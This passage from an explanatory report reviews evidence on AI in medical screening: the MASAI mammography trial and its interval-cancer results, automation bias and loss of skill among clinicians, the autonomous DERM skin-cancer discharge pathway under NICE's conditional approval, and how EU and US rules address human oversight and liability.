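| Fenton and colleagues: cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Lehman and colleagues: sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman and colleagues: specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues: cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

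In the first study, the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity was not. Biopsies increased by about a fifth. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (NIH, 2007) reports the researchers' estimate that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women were recalled needlessly and 14 had unnecessary biopsies. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2007) replied that accuracy had fallen because of false alarms, not because radiologists had found fewer cancers, and that newer versions might do better. In the later data, the extra false alarms had disappeared, but CAD still did not improve accuracy.

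Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without it and 83.3% with it. This looks like automation bias, and the researchers cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions when CAD hadn't marked them. But they urge caution about the result, which came from a subgroup. Clinics may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

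The number of marks probably explains much of the failure. Even on the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, a radiologist using CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss nearly every mark could easily dismiss the useful one too.

In a randomised trial, one radiologist using CAD found almost as many cancers as two radiologists reading together. For *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women in England. Most were assigned to have their mammograms read both ways. Of 227 cancers, the two radiologists found 199 and the single radiologist with CAD found 198, with slightly more recalls (3.9% compared with 3.4%). However, no group had its mammograms read by one radiologist without CAD,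 so we can't tell how many of those 198 cancers the radiologist would have found anyway. The American studies did compare reading with and without CAD, and found no benefit from it.

### How the MASAI trial used AI

In the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, researchers at Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women from four screening sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software was Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each whole number would cover about a tenth of women.

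One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only after finishing their own reading. The worklist flagged women with roughly the top 1% of scores as extra high risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

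Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they meant to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that cancer is very unlikely should raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows that it is fairly likely should look harder and miss fewer cancers. This approach uses the prevalence effect that Evans and colleagues measured. If a low score is wrong, however, the radiologist may miss the cancer because the score led them not to expect one.

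The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so differences in skill between readers are unlikely to explain the results.

### More cancers found with less reading

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

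| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

In MASAI, radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, which saved nearly 1,000 hours if they read 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and seven more false positives. Fenton's team had earlier estimated that computer-aided detection (CAD) led to 156 needless recalls for each extra cancer detected.

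A higher detection rate isn't necessarily good for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding them, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to surgery and other treatment that the woman did not need. Nobody can tell whether an individual patient has been overdiagnosed, but the types of cancer found give some indication of whether overdiagnosis has occurred. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. In situ cancers of the lowest grade, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase, with three in each group. But among the invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The extra cancers therefore probably include both harmful and harmless ones.

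### Interval cancers and the non-inferiority test

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. The trial did not measure deaths, which would take many more years.

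*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Given the group sizes, these rates amount to about 82 and 93 cancers.

A non-inferiority trial asks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. Researchers use this design when the new method has some other advantage, such as less work, that would justify using it even if it only did about as well. The MASAI team had set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to lie below 1.20. The standard formula for that interval is approximately

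0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)),

where 0.88 is the ratio of the rates. It runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed.

It passed narrowly. By the same formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have put the upper end of the confidence interval at 1.21. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of 100,000 women leaves wide uncertainty. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In a group of 53,000 women, that range is 37 fewer interval cancers to 15 more.

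The trial therefore gives good evidence that this way of using AI does not cause a large increase in interval cancers, but it does not show whether AI reduces them. Hall (2026), in the press report *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, goes further and writes that AI brought about a 12% reduction, though he also quotes the researchers as saying that the study was not powered to show superiority. The headline of Allegretto's press report, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reverses the result. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but these numbers are small enough that this difference too could be due to chance.

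### Where the higher sensitivity comes from

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. This is 338/(338 + 82) for the AI group and 262/(262 + 93) for the control group.

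The totals are 420 cancers in the group screened with AI support and 355 in the other. Because the researchers assigned women at random to groups of almost equal size, both groups should have contained about the same number of cancers. A gap of 65 is more than chance would usually produce. Most of it must come from cancers that AI-supported screening found and that would otherwise have gone undetected for at least two more years.

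If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group would have had roughly 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had about 11 fewer. Some of the rest would have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been larger and harder to treat, so finding them early is a benefit. Others might never have been found in the woman's lifetime. Both kinds count as successes when sensitivity is calculated.

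The next screening round should help to distinguish these two explanations. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, that round should find fewer cancers than usual in the women who had AI-supported screening. If many of the extra cancers were harmless, it will find about as many as usual. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study this.

### How often radiologists overruled the AI

Gommers and colleagues do not report a catch rate, but the trial's first analysis, by Lång and colleagues, shows what radiologists did at each score. It covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group and omits 306 for whom the software failed to produce a score.

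| AI score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |

Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women the software flagged as extra high risk, although they had been instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Of those 189 women, 136 had cancer. Hernström and colleagues point out that the radiologists' judgement kept the number of false alarms down.

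Some of the women whom radiologists did not recall probably had cancer as well. Norwegian researchers ran the same version of Transpara on old mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers at screening*. Of the interval cancers, 39.4% had a score of 10 at the previous screening. If the share was similar in MASAI, up to about 30 of the 82 interval cancers were in women whom the software had placed in its top group and radiologists had cleared.

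Radiologists recalled 259 women with low scores, from 1 to 7, and found six cancers. The other 253 recalls were false alarms, about 40% of the group's total. Radiologists recalled some of the 259 women because they had reported a symptom, such as a lump, which the software had no information about. This weakens any argument from these figures that the software could read low-scoring mammograms alone.

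The table can't show how many cancers with low scores the radiologists missed. Lång and colleagues write that access to the AI's output "did not seem to introduce a detrimental automation bias", because the false positive rate stayed the same. That suggests radiologists were not following false alarms, but it doesn't show whether they trusted low scores and overlooked tumours, since missed tumours don't raise the false positive rate.

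The researchers could still measure this. Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the software on the control group's mammograms, which pairs of radiologists had read without it. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have about the same number of cancers with low scores. If the unaided pairs found noticeably more of them, the difference would be the number missed in the AI group because a low score reassured the radiologist or because there was no second reader.

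### Whether the results apply elsewhere

All the reading took place at one unit in Malmö, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A clinic with less experienced readers might not get the same results from single reading.

Swedish radiologists also recall fewer women than American radiologists do. The recall rate was about 2% in MASAI, compared with about 9% in the American data that Lehman and colleagues analysed. American clinics already use one reader per mammogram, so AI could not save them a second reading. MASAI did not test whether AI improves on one radiologist working alone.

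The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics don't routinely collect it. Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the population they drew on has an immigrant background, so the women in the trial probably had varied backgrounds. But the trial data can't be used to check whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

The trial used version 1.7.0 of the software and enrolled its last women in 2022. A newer version may be more accurate, but no one has shown that radiologists would respond to it in the same way. The team has kept the mammograms so that it can rerun them with updated software, which will show how the scores change but not what a radiologist would have done after seeing them.

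### PRAIM and other studies

Germany's PRAIM study was larger, covering 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, but less controlled. Eisemann and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use an AI-supported viewer. A mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the viewer.

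The viewer labelled some mammograms as normal. It also had a safety net, an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Because it came only after she had made a decision, it could point out something she had overlooked without influencing her first search. Radiologists kept their original decision after most alerts, but the alerts still led to about 200 cancer diagnoses.

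With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. After statistical adjustment, the increase was 17.6%, and the recall rate was slightly lower. Adjustment was needed because radiologists chose when to use AI. If they had used it more often for suspicious mammograms, the AI group would have contained more cancers even if the software had not helped. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read the mammogram and for the software's prediction, but could not adjust for unrecorded reasons for using AI. The study also had no data on interval cancers when it was published. Its main value is that it shows a similar benefit in another country, with another product, when radiologists are free to choose when to use AI.

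Other screening studies mostly found gains in detection too, though the size varied. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study of about 12,000 women in which detection on mammograms was 8.1 per 1,000, up from 5.7 among earlier patients. In two studies, one in Sweden and one in Hungary, where each mammogram was read both with and without AI, detection rose by only 4% to 5%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI gained more because its radiologists saw the scores and marks while they were reading. Different software could also explain the larger gain.

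The gain in cancer detection in MASAI grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to use the software better, or come to trust it more. The confidence intervals of the two figures overlap heavily, so the increase may also be due to chance.

According to Allegretto, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported when the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. Evidence from trials outside mammography is thinner. In a South Korean trial published in 2023, Nam and colleagues randomly assigned 10,476 people having a routine chest X-ray to a reading with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found lung nodules that needed action in 31 people, compared with 13 when radiologists read without it. In a single-hospital trial that Han and colleagues reported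 in 2022, trainee doctors correctly diagnosed 54% of skin growths with AI and 44% without it. The benefit was mainly among trainees from outside dermatology. Neither trial was designed to show whether patients lived longer.

### Why these results and the laboratory results can both be true

When experienced readers in the Nottingham experiment could see the software's output, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. In the MASAI trial, however, screening with AI found more cancers overall than screening without it. The simplest explanation for the difference is that cancers the software rates as low risk are so rare in screening that even a large effect on them barely changes the total.

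The figures from MASAI's first 40,000 AI-supported women allow a rough estimate of how many extra cancers were missed. Radiologists found six cancers among women with scores of 1 to 7, for whom the software showed no marks. If they caught these at the 39% rate measured in Nottingham with AI, about 15 such cancers existed. Two unaided readers who each caught 71%, and whose mistakes were independent, would have found about 14. On these assumptions, AI and the loss of the second reader together led to about eight more missed cancers. This loss would not be visible in the total, because the AI group had 41 more cancers detected than the control group in the same analysis.

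Automation bias on cancers the software misses would not be detectable in the rate of interval cancers either. Eight missed cancers in 40,000 women scale up to about 11 in the full AI group, and not all of them would cause symptoms within two years. The confidence interval for the difference in interval cancers ranges from 37 fewer to 15 more. MASAI's results are therefore equally compatible with strong automation bias on these cancers and with none.

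The two settings also differ in ways that should have protected the MASAI readers. They were told to finish their own reading before they saw any marks, whereas the software outlined suspicious areas for the readers in Nottingham. The MASAI readers had also worked with the software for months and could learn from the results of the women they recalled. But they saw a low score before they started, and for 93% of women there was no second reader to correct them.

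### Loss of skill

AI might make doctors worse at reading images without it, even if it makes them better while they use it. That would matter when the software fails or a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it. It would also gradually weaken doctors' ability to check the software, because they need to read well without help to catch what it misses.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the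 three months after.

The fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but loss of skill is not the only possible cause. The study compared two periods, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. AI usually raises detection, so something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to having help, which would do the same harm to patients but be easier to reverse.

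Radiology has no comparable study of doctors before and after they began using AI, but two of the mammography studies contain indirect evidence. The 107 American radiologists who worked both with and without CAD used it for a median of 93% of their mammograms. They still found 89.6% of cancers on the mammograms they read without it, so heavy use of CAD had not obviously damaged their skill. But CAD produced so many false marks that they could hardly have come to depend on it.

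MASAI offers a better test, because its radiologists used a much more accurate system and kept reading without it for the control group. If they had lost skill over the 20 months of the trial, they should have found fewer cancers in that group, but they found 5.0 per 1,000 women, about the same as the programme had found before the trial. A small loss might not show in that figure, and because two radiologists read each of those mammograms, one could have made up for the other. The radiologists also got regular practice without AI, since about half the women were randomly assigned to the control group.

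A hospital could keep a smaller version of that arrangement after it adopts AI by having radiologists do one reading session in ten without the software. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would then read 500 unaided. At 5 detectable cancers per 1,000 women, those 500 would include only two or three cancers, too few to judge her individually. But the unaided readings of 16 such radiologists would include about 40 cancers a year, enough for the hospital to notice a large fall in unaided detection within a few years.

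## Systems that clear patients without a doctor, and the rules on oversight

Autonomous use avoids automation bias because no doctor sees the case and can be misled by the system, but it also removes the person who might have caught the system's mistake. Hospitals in England already use AI this way for skin lesions. Stanciuc reports that all 18 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the South East region, which serves about 9 million people, are starting to use such a system from autumn 2026 (*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, 2026).

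### From photograph to discharge letter

Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented results for AI software used at two hospital sites at a European dermatology congress that ended on 3 October 2026. The software is almost certainly DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, although HealthDay (2026) does not name it. HealthDay describes a class III device, the European Union's highest-risk class, and Skin Analytics says DERM is the only AI certified in that class for autonomous use.

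The pathway begins when a family doctor urgently refers someone for suspected skin cancer. According to Skin Analytics' *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways*, the patient goes to an imaging clinic, where staff ask for consent, record the medical history and photograph the lesion through a dermatoscope. The software checks that the picture is a dermoscopy image of adequate quality, then classifies the lesion using only the image, not the history.

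DERM sorts lesions into seven categories: melanoma, two other skin cancers, three early or possible precursors of cancer, and benign. If a lesion has features of more than one category, the software assigns the most serious, so a dark growth that resembles both a harmless keratosis and a melanoma is classed as melanoma. When the result is benign, the hospital discharges the patient from the urgent pathway with a letter and advice on when to seek help again. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the images remotely and decides what to do next.

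In Thomas's study, 8,391 patients went through this pathway, and 86% consented to an autonomous decision.

| Share of patients | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's result allowed discharge | 37% | 32% |
| Discharged on the software's result alone | 31% | 25% |
| Discharged by the remote dermatologist | 24% | 25% |

So between 2,100 and 2,600 people went home without a clinician assessing their images. HealthDay attributes the gap between the first two rows to exclusions but does not list them. Refusals could explain most of the gap, since 86% of 37% is about 32%, and 86% of 32% is about 28%.

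### What the conference report leaves open

Doctors took biopsies from 26% to 29% of patients in the autonomous pathway, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. The two groups probably differed from the start, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the software prevented needless surgery. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, explains in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that family doctors still send some patients straight to a face-to-face appointment, including those with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer. Those patients would need more biopsies whatever software the hospital used.

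Thomas and colleagues estimate that, compared with face-to-face care, the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time, a 62% gain in capacity. A hospital can save much of that time without AI by having dermatologists look at photographs. In an evaluation of DERM summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group, staff called the effect on capacity "transformational", but the evaluators could not tell whether DERM or the switch to photographs had caused it.

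On safety, HealthDay reports only that false negatives were rare and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". It does not give the number of missed cancers or the length of follow-up. A full paper may include these figures. The results so far show that hospitals can run such a pathway and that most patients accept it, but provide much less information about how many cancers it misses. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, paid for part of the study.

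### Counting cancers among people sent home

Researchers usually learn that a system has cleared a patient who had cancer only if the patient comes back. Some patients will go to a different hospital, and others have slow-growing cancers that they may ignore for years. When a melanoma turns up later, someone has to find the old photograph and confirm that it shows the same lesion. Even then, the lesion may have been harmless when the photograph was taken.

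Incomplete follow-up makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose 60 of 1,000 referred patients have skin cancer and the system flags 57 of them, a sensitivity of 95%. If only one of the three missed patients returns during the study, the researchers will count 58 cancers and report a sensitivity of 98%. If none returns, they will report 100%.

Medscape's *AI Can Flag Skin Cancer With Near-Perfect Accuracy* reports that in a 2023 study from Birmingham, AI software caught 189 of 190 skin cancers, and a dermatologist who reviewed the same cases caught the other one. Without this second reader, the researchers might have known of only 189 cancers and credited the software with catching them all. The dermatologist could see the AI's answer, so both may have missed some cancers. The congress organisers announced in *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new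 study shows* (2023) that the software had detected 100% of melanomas (59 of 59). By the Wilson formula, a true sensitivity of 94% is compatible with that result.

Stanciuc reports monitoring data from Skin Analytics in which DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". The second figure is presumably the negative predictive value, which is high partly because few referred patients have cancer. NICE reports that only 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so a hospital that discharged people at random would be right 94% of the time. At 99.5%, one cleared patient in 200 has cancer, which would be 10 to 13 of the people discharged at Thomas's two sites.

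Studies in which every patient has a biopsy give better evidence on sensitivity, because no cancer can go uncounted through lack of follow-up. In the DERM+ study that HealthDay described in April 2026, the software caught all 102 squamous cell carcinomas but only about 118 of the 126 melanomas. Doctors had found these lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, so the melanomas may have been harder or easier to classify than those in an ordinary referral clinic.

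National records could supply much of the missing follow-up. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests using the English cancer registry, which records diagnoses wherever patients receive them. Matching everyone DERM has discharged to that registry two or three years later would show how many had since been diagnosed with skin cancer. Someone would still have to work out which of those cancers were already in the photograph.

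### NICE's conditional approval

In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for NHS use over three years while the company gathers more evidence. Hospitals may use it with or without a professional reviewing the lesions it clears. NICE's committee set conditions to limit the risk, including regular monitoring. A professional must also review every patient with black or brown skin, because the studies included very few such patients. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

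The evidence before the committee was mixed. Skin Analytics submitted data on 85,955 lesions from NHS services and reported a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, but only 27,747 of those lesions had been assessed by a recent version of the software and had a final diagnosis. In one comparison, DERM's sensitivity was 94.0%, against 97.0% for dermatologists reading photographs. In another, it was 96.0%, against 93.8% for dermatologists in face-to-face appointments. The confidence intervals overlapped in both. The committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, although neither study was designed to show that it was equivalent.

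Specificity varied far more. It was 73.3% in the first comparison, about the same as for dermatologists reading photographs, but 45.0% in the second, where dermatologists examining patients face to face reached 77.4%. Low specificity means the software sends more harmless lesions to the dermatologists whose time it is supposed to save, though it doesn't endanger patients directly.

In March 2026, NICE stopped listing a comparison of DERM with dermatologists reading photographs as evidence it must have before a final decision. NICE's plan now lists that comparison as helpful, but elsewhere still lists evidence on diagnostic accuracy as essential. Under the plan, the company should also collect separate data for autonomous and reviewed use. Pooling the data would count cancers that reviewers caught as if the software had found them.

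The conditions are weaker in practice than they look. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that NICE's measures to reduce risk are "guidance only and can be considered at a local level". NICE also warned services to consider the three-year limit when negotiating contracts, but the South East rollout runs for three years from autumn 2026, ending more than a year after that limit expires.

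The British Association of Dermatologists took a stricter view than NICE. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, it recommended that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence.

In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a class III version of DERM that works with an ordinary smartphone camera and can clear a lesion in a pharmacy without a clinician's review. Regulators have examined it, unlike most of the phone apps that failed the Northwestern test. But the company supports it largely with DERM's record in hospitals, where trained staff take magnified images. NICE's committee noted that DERM's accuracy relies on those images, so DERM Zero needs its own accuracy figures.

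### What a dermatologist's second look adds

Before hospitals used DERM autonomously, many had a dermatologist review the lesions it cleared. Their experience gives a rare estimate of how much a human check helps. The group that assessed the evidence for NICE calculated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, a second read would raise it to about 98%, catching about three in five of the cancers that DERM missed. At two NHS trusts, however, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharge decisions, and almost all of those lesions must have been harmless.

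Together, these figures give a rough idea of the trade-off for 1,000 referrals, 60 of them with cancer, assuming a specificity of 42%. The company's economic model uses that specificity, and it fits the discharge rates at Thomas's sites.

| | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 60 | 57 | about 59 |
| Patients cleared | about 400 | 200 to 240 |

The second reader finds about two more cancers and keeps 160 to 200 people on the urgent pathway, roughly 90 to 110 for each extra cancer. If all errors count equally, this check fails the condition that more than half of a doctor's changes must be right. But keeping someone on the pathway usually means another look at the lesion, and missing a melanoma can be fatal, so many patients would want the check. Skin Analytics charges £17 per case for a second read, which comes to about £3,800 for each extra cancer, excluding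 the cost of seeing the people whose discharge the reader overturned.

The figures come from different groups of patients, so combining them this way may not be accurate. Some second readers may also have overturned a discharge because a harmless lesion needed treatment. Even so, the figures show that a human check on an accurate system is not always a formality.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

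ChestLink, the system that reports normal chest X-rays in the European Union, works on the same principle as DERM. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on X-rays from Danish hospitals. ChestLink missed fewer abnormal X-rays than the radiologists' original reports had, but its confidence was high enough to clear only a minority of the normal ones.

ChestLink is this cautious because it has to exclude everything a chest X-ray can show, from a collapsed lung to a faint nodule, whereas DERM only has to exclude skin cancer in one lesion. Hospitals whose patients are mostly old or ill have few entirely normal X-rays for the system to clear. Radiologists also read normal X-rays quickly, so the system saves less time than the number of cleared images suggests.

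An error is also more likely to be discovered with an X-ray than in the skin pathway. The doctor who ordered the X-ray is still treating the patient and can order a CT scan if a cough persists, although a normal report may lead the doctor to wait. After discharge from the skin pathway, only the patient is still watching the lesion.

### What European and American law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the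 necessary competence, training and authority. AI in medical devices counts as high-risk if an outside body has to certify the device, as it does for DERM.

The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to take effect for them in August 2027, but amendments that came into force in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) delayed the high-risk rules. The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. Britain has left the EU, so the Act will not govern how NHS hospitals use DERM.

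Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used, but it does not require a person to review every output. A manufacturer could argue that clinicians oversee an autonomous system if they monitor its results and can switch it off. Regulators will have to decide how much monitoring is enough.

For systems that advise a doctor, requiring the doctor to be aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Radiologists in one experiment watched a video about the weaknesses of AI and still followed its wrong suggestions. A stronger rule would require manufacturers to test clinicians on a sample of the product's real errors and measure how many they catch.

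The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no equivalent of Article 14. A company usually gets imaging software cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale, meaning about as safe and effective for the same purpose. Tests on stored images are often enough. For software that reorders a queue, the company measures accuracy and how quickly the alert arrives. For software that marks suspicious areas, it commonly runs a reader study. The company does not normally have to show that patients do better when the software is used.

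Most of the 1,430 authorisations on the FDA's list at the end of 2025 used this route. A reader study comes closer than the others to testing oversight, but it reports an average over all cases, so a product can pass even if radiologists using it find fewer of the cancers it misses than they would without it.

The labelling then assigns responsibility to clinicians. The FDA-cleared description of Aidoc's queue-sorting software, for example, makes those who receive an alert responsible for viewing the full images. This keeps the product within its tested role, since nobody has shown that its alerts can replace a reading. But making radiologists responsible doesn't give them more time or make them better at reading images. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

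### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with the AI

American courts have decided few cases about diagnostic AI, so researchers have tested how jurors might react. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave members of the public a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain haemorrhage or a lung cancer. In some versions, the radiologist had worked without AI. In others, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

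Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist did not do clearly better than one who had worked alone. Participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they were told how often it raised false alarms, at least in the haemorrhage case.

An earlier experiment found that following AI advice can give doctors some protection. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked mock jurors about doctors who had chosen a drug dose with AI advice. The jurors were less harsh on doctors who accepted advice to give the standard treatment than on those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment did not protect doctors in the same way.

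These participants read short summaries alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a courtroom. The direction of the effects still matters, because doctors may change their decisions in anticipation of lawsuits. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's mark leaves a record of the disagreement, which a lawyer can show to a jury if the patient turns out to have cancer, so recalling the patient is legally safer for the radiologist. The MASAI radiologists, who recalled fewer than half of the women in the software's highest-risk group, might well have recalled more if they had feared a lawsuit over each decision.

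If a patient is injured after a system clears them without a doctor, they would have to bring a claim against the hospital that chose the system or the company that made it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, makes claims against the company easier because it counts software as a product and doesn't require the patient to prove negligence.

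### Whether to keep the doctor

The strongest reason not to have dermatologists check these results is that they could spend the time on other patients. NICE's committee heard that England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 unfilled full-time posts in 2021, and a waiting list of 441,000 dermatology appointments in July 2024. Some of the patients waiting have painful conditions such as psoriasis, and they wait longer because urgent referrals, most of which turn out to be harmless, are seen first. If DERM clears 400 of 1,000 referrals, the share with cancer rises from 6% of all referrals to about 9.5% of those remaining, so dermatologists find more cancers per hour.

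These savings are still partly a forecast. The committee's clinical experts pointed out that DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion. Someone whose rash or growth is not cancer may still need a diagnosis, and would then join the routine queue instead of getting one at the first appointment. Patients who do not trust the result may also go back to their family doctor.

Patients' answers depend on what researchers ask. Most people in Thomas's study accepted an autonomous decision when a hospital offered one. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face examination and worried about AI working without professional review. Interviews with 21 people who had been offered DERM found high satisfaction, mainly because the service was quick, though some found a clinician's review an important reassurance.

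In a larger study, researchers asked more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and family doctors to choose between imaginary AI tools with different features. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports that accuracy mattered most, above all not missing cancers, and that accuracy mattered even more to the doctors. Participants also preferred tools used by clinicians in a doctor's surgery to tools used by patients at home, because they wanted to be able to talk to someone about the lesion.

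That preference is a stronger objection to DERM Zero than to the hospital pathway, where patients have already seen a family doctor and meet staff at the imaging clinic. The study did not ask people to choose between an autonomous answer this week and a dermatologist's in a month, which is closer to the choice many NHS patients face. The 86% consent rate reflects real decisions, but HealthDay does not report how long those who refused had to wait.

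A hospital can meet patients' wish to talk to someone without having a person check their results. It can give every discharged patient a number to call and a face-to-face appointment on request. It can also name a clinician who is responsible for the whole system and has the power to change or suspend its use. Such oversight matters more for software than for a single doctor, because one faulty update could cause the same mistake in all 18 trusts at once.

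The named clinician would need to know what the system misses, which is hard to find out in a fully autonomous pathway. To detect automation bias, NICE suggests that Skin Analytics track how often DERM and clinicians disagree, but this isn't possible for patients whom DERM discharges without a clinician's assessment.

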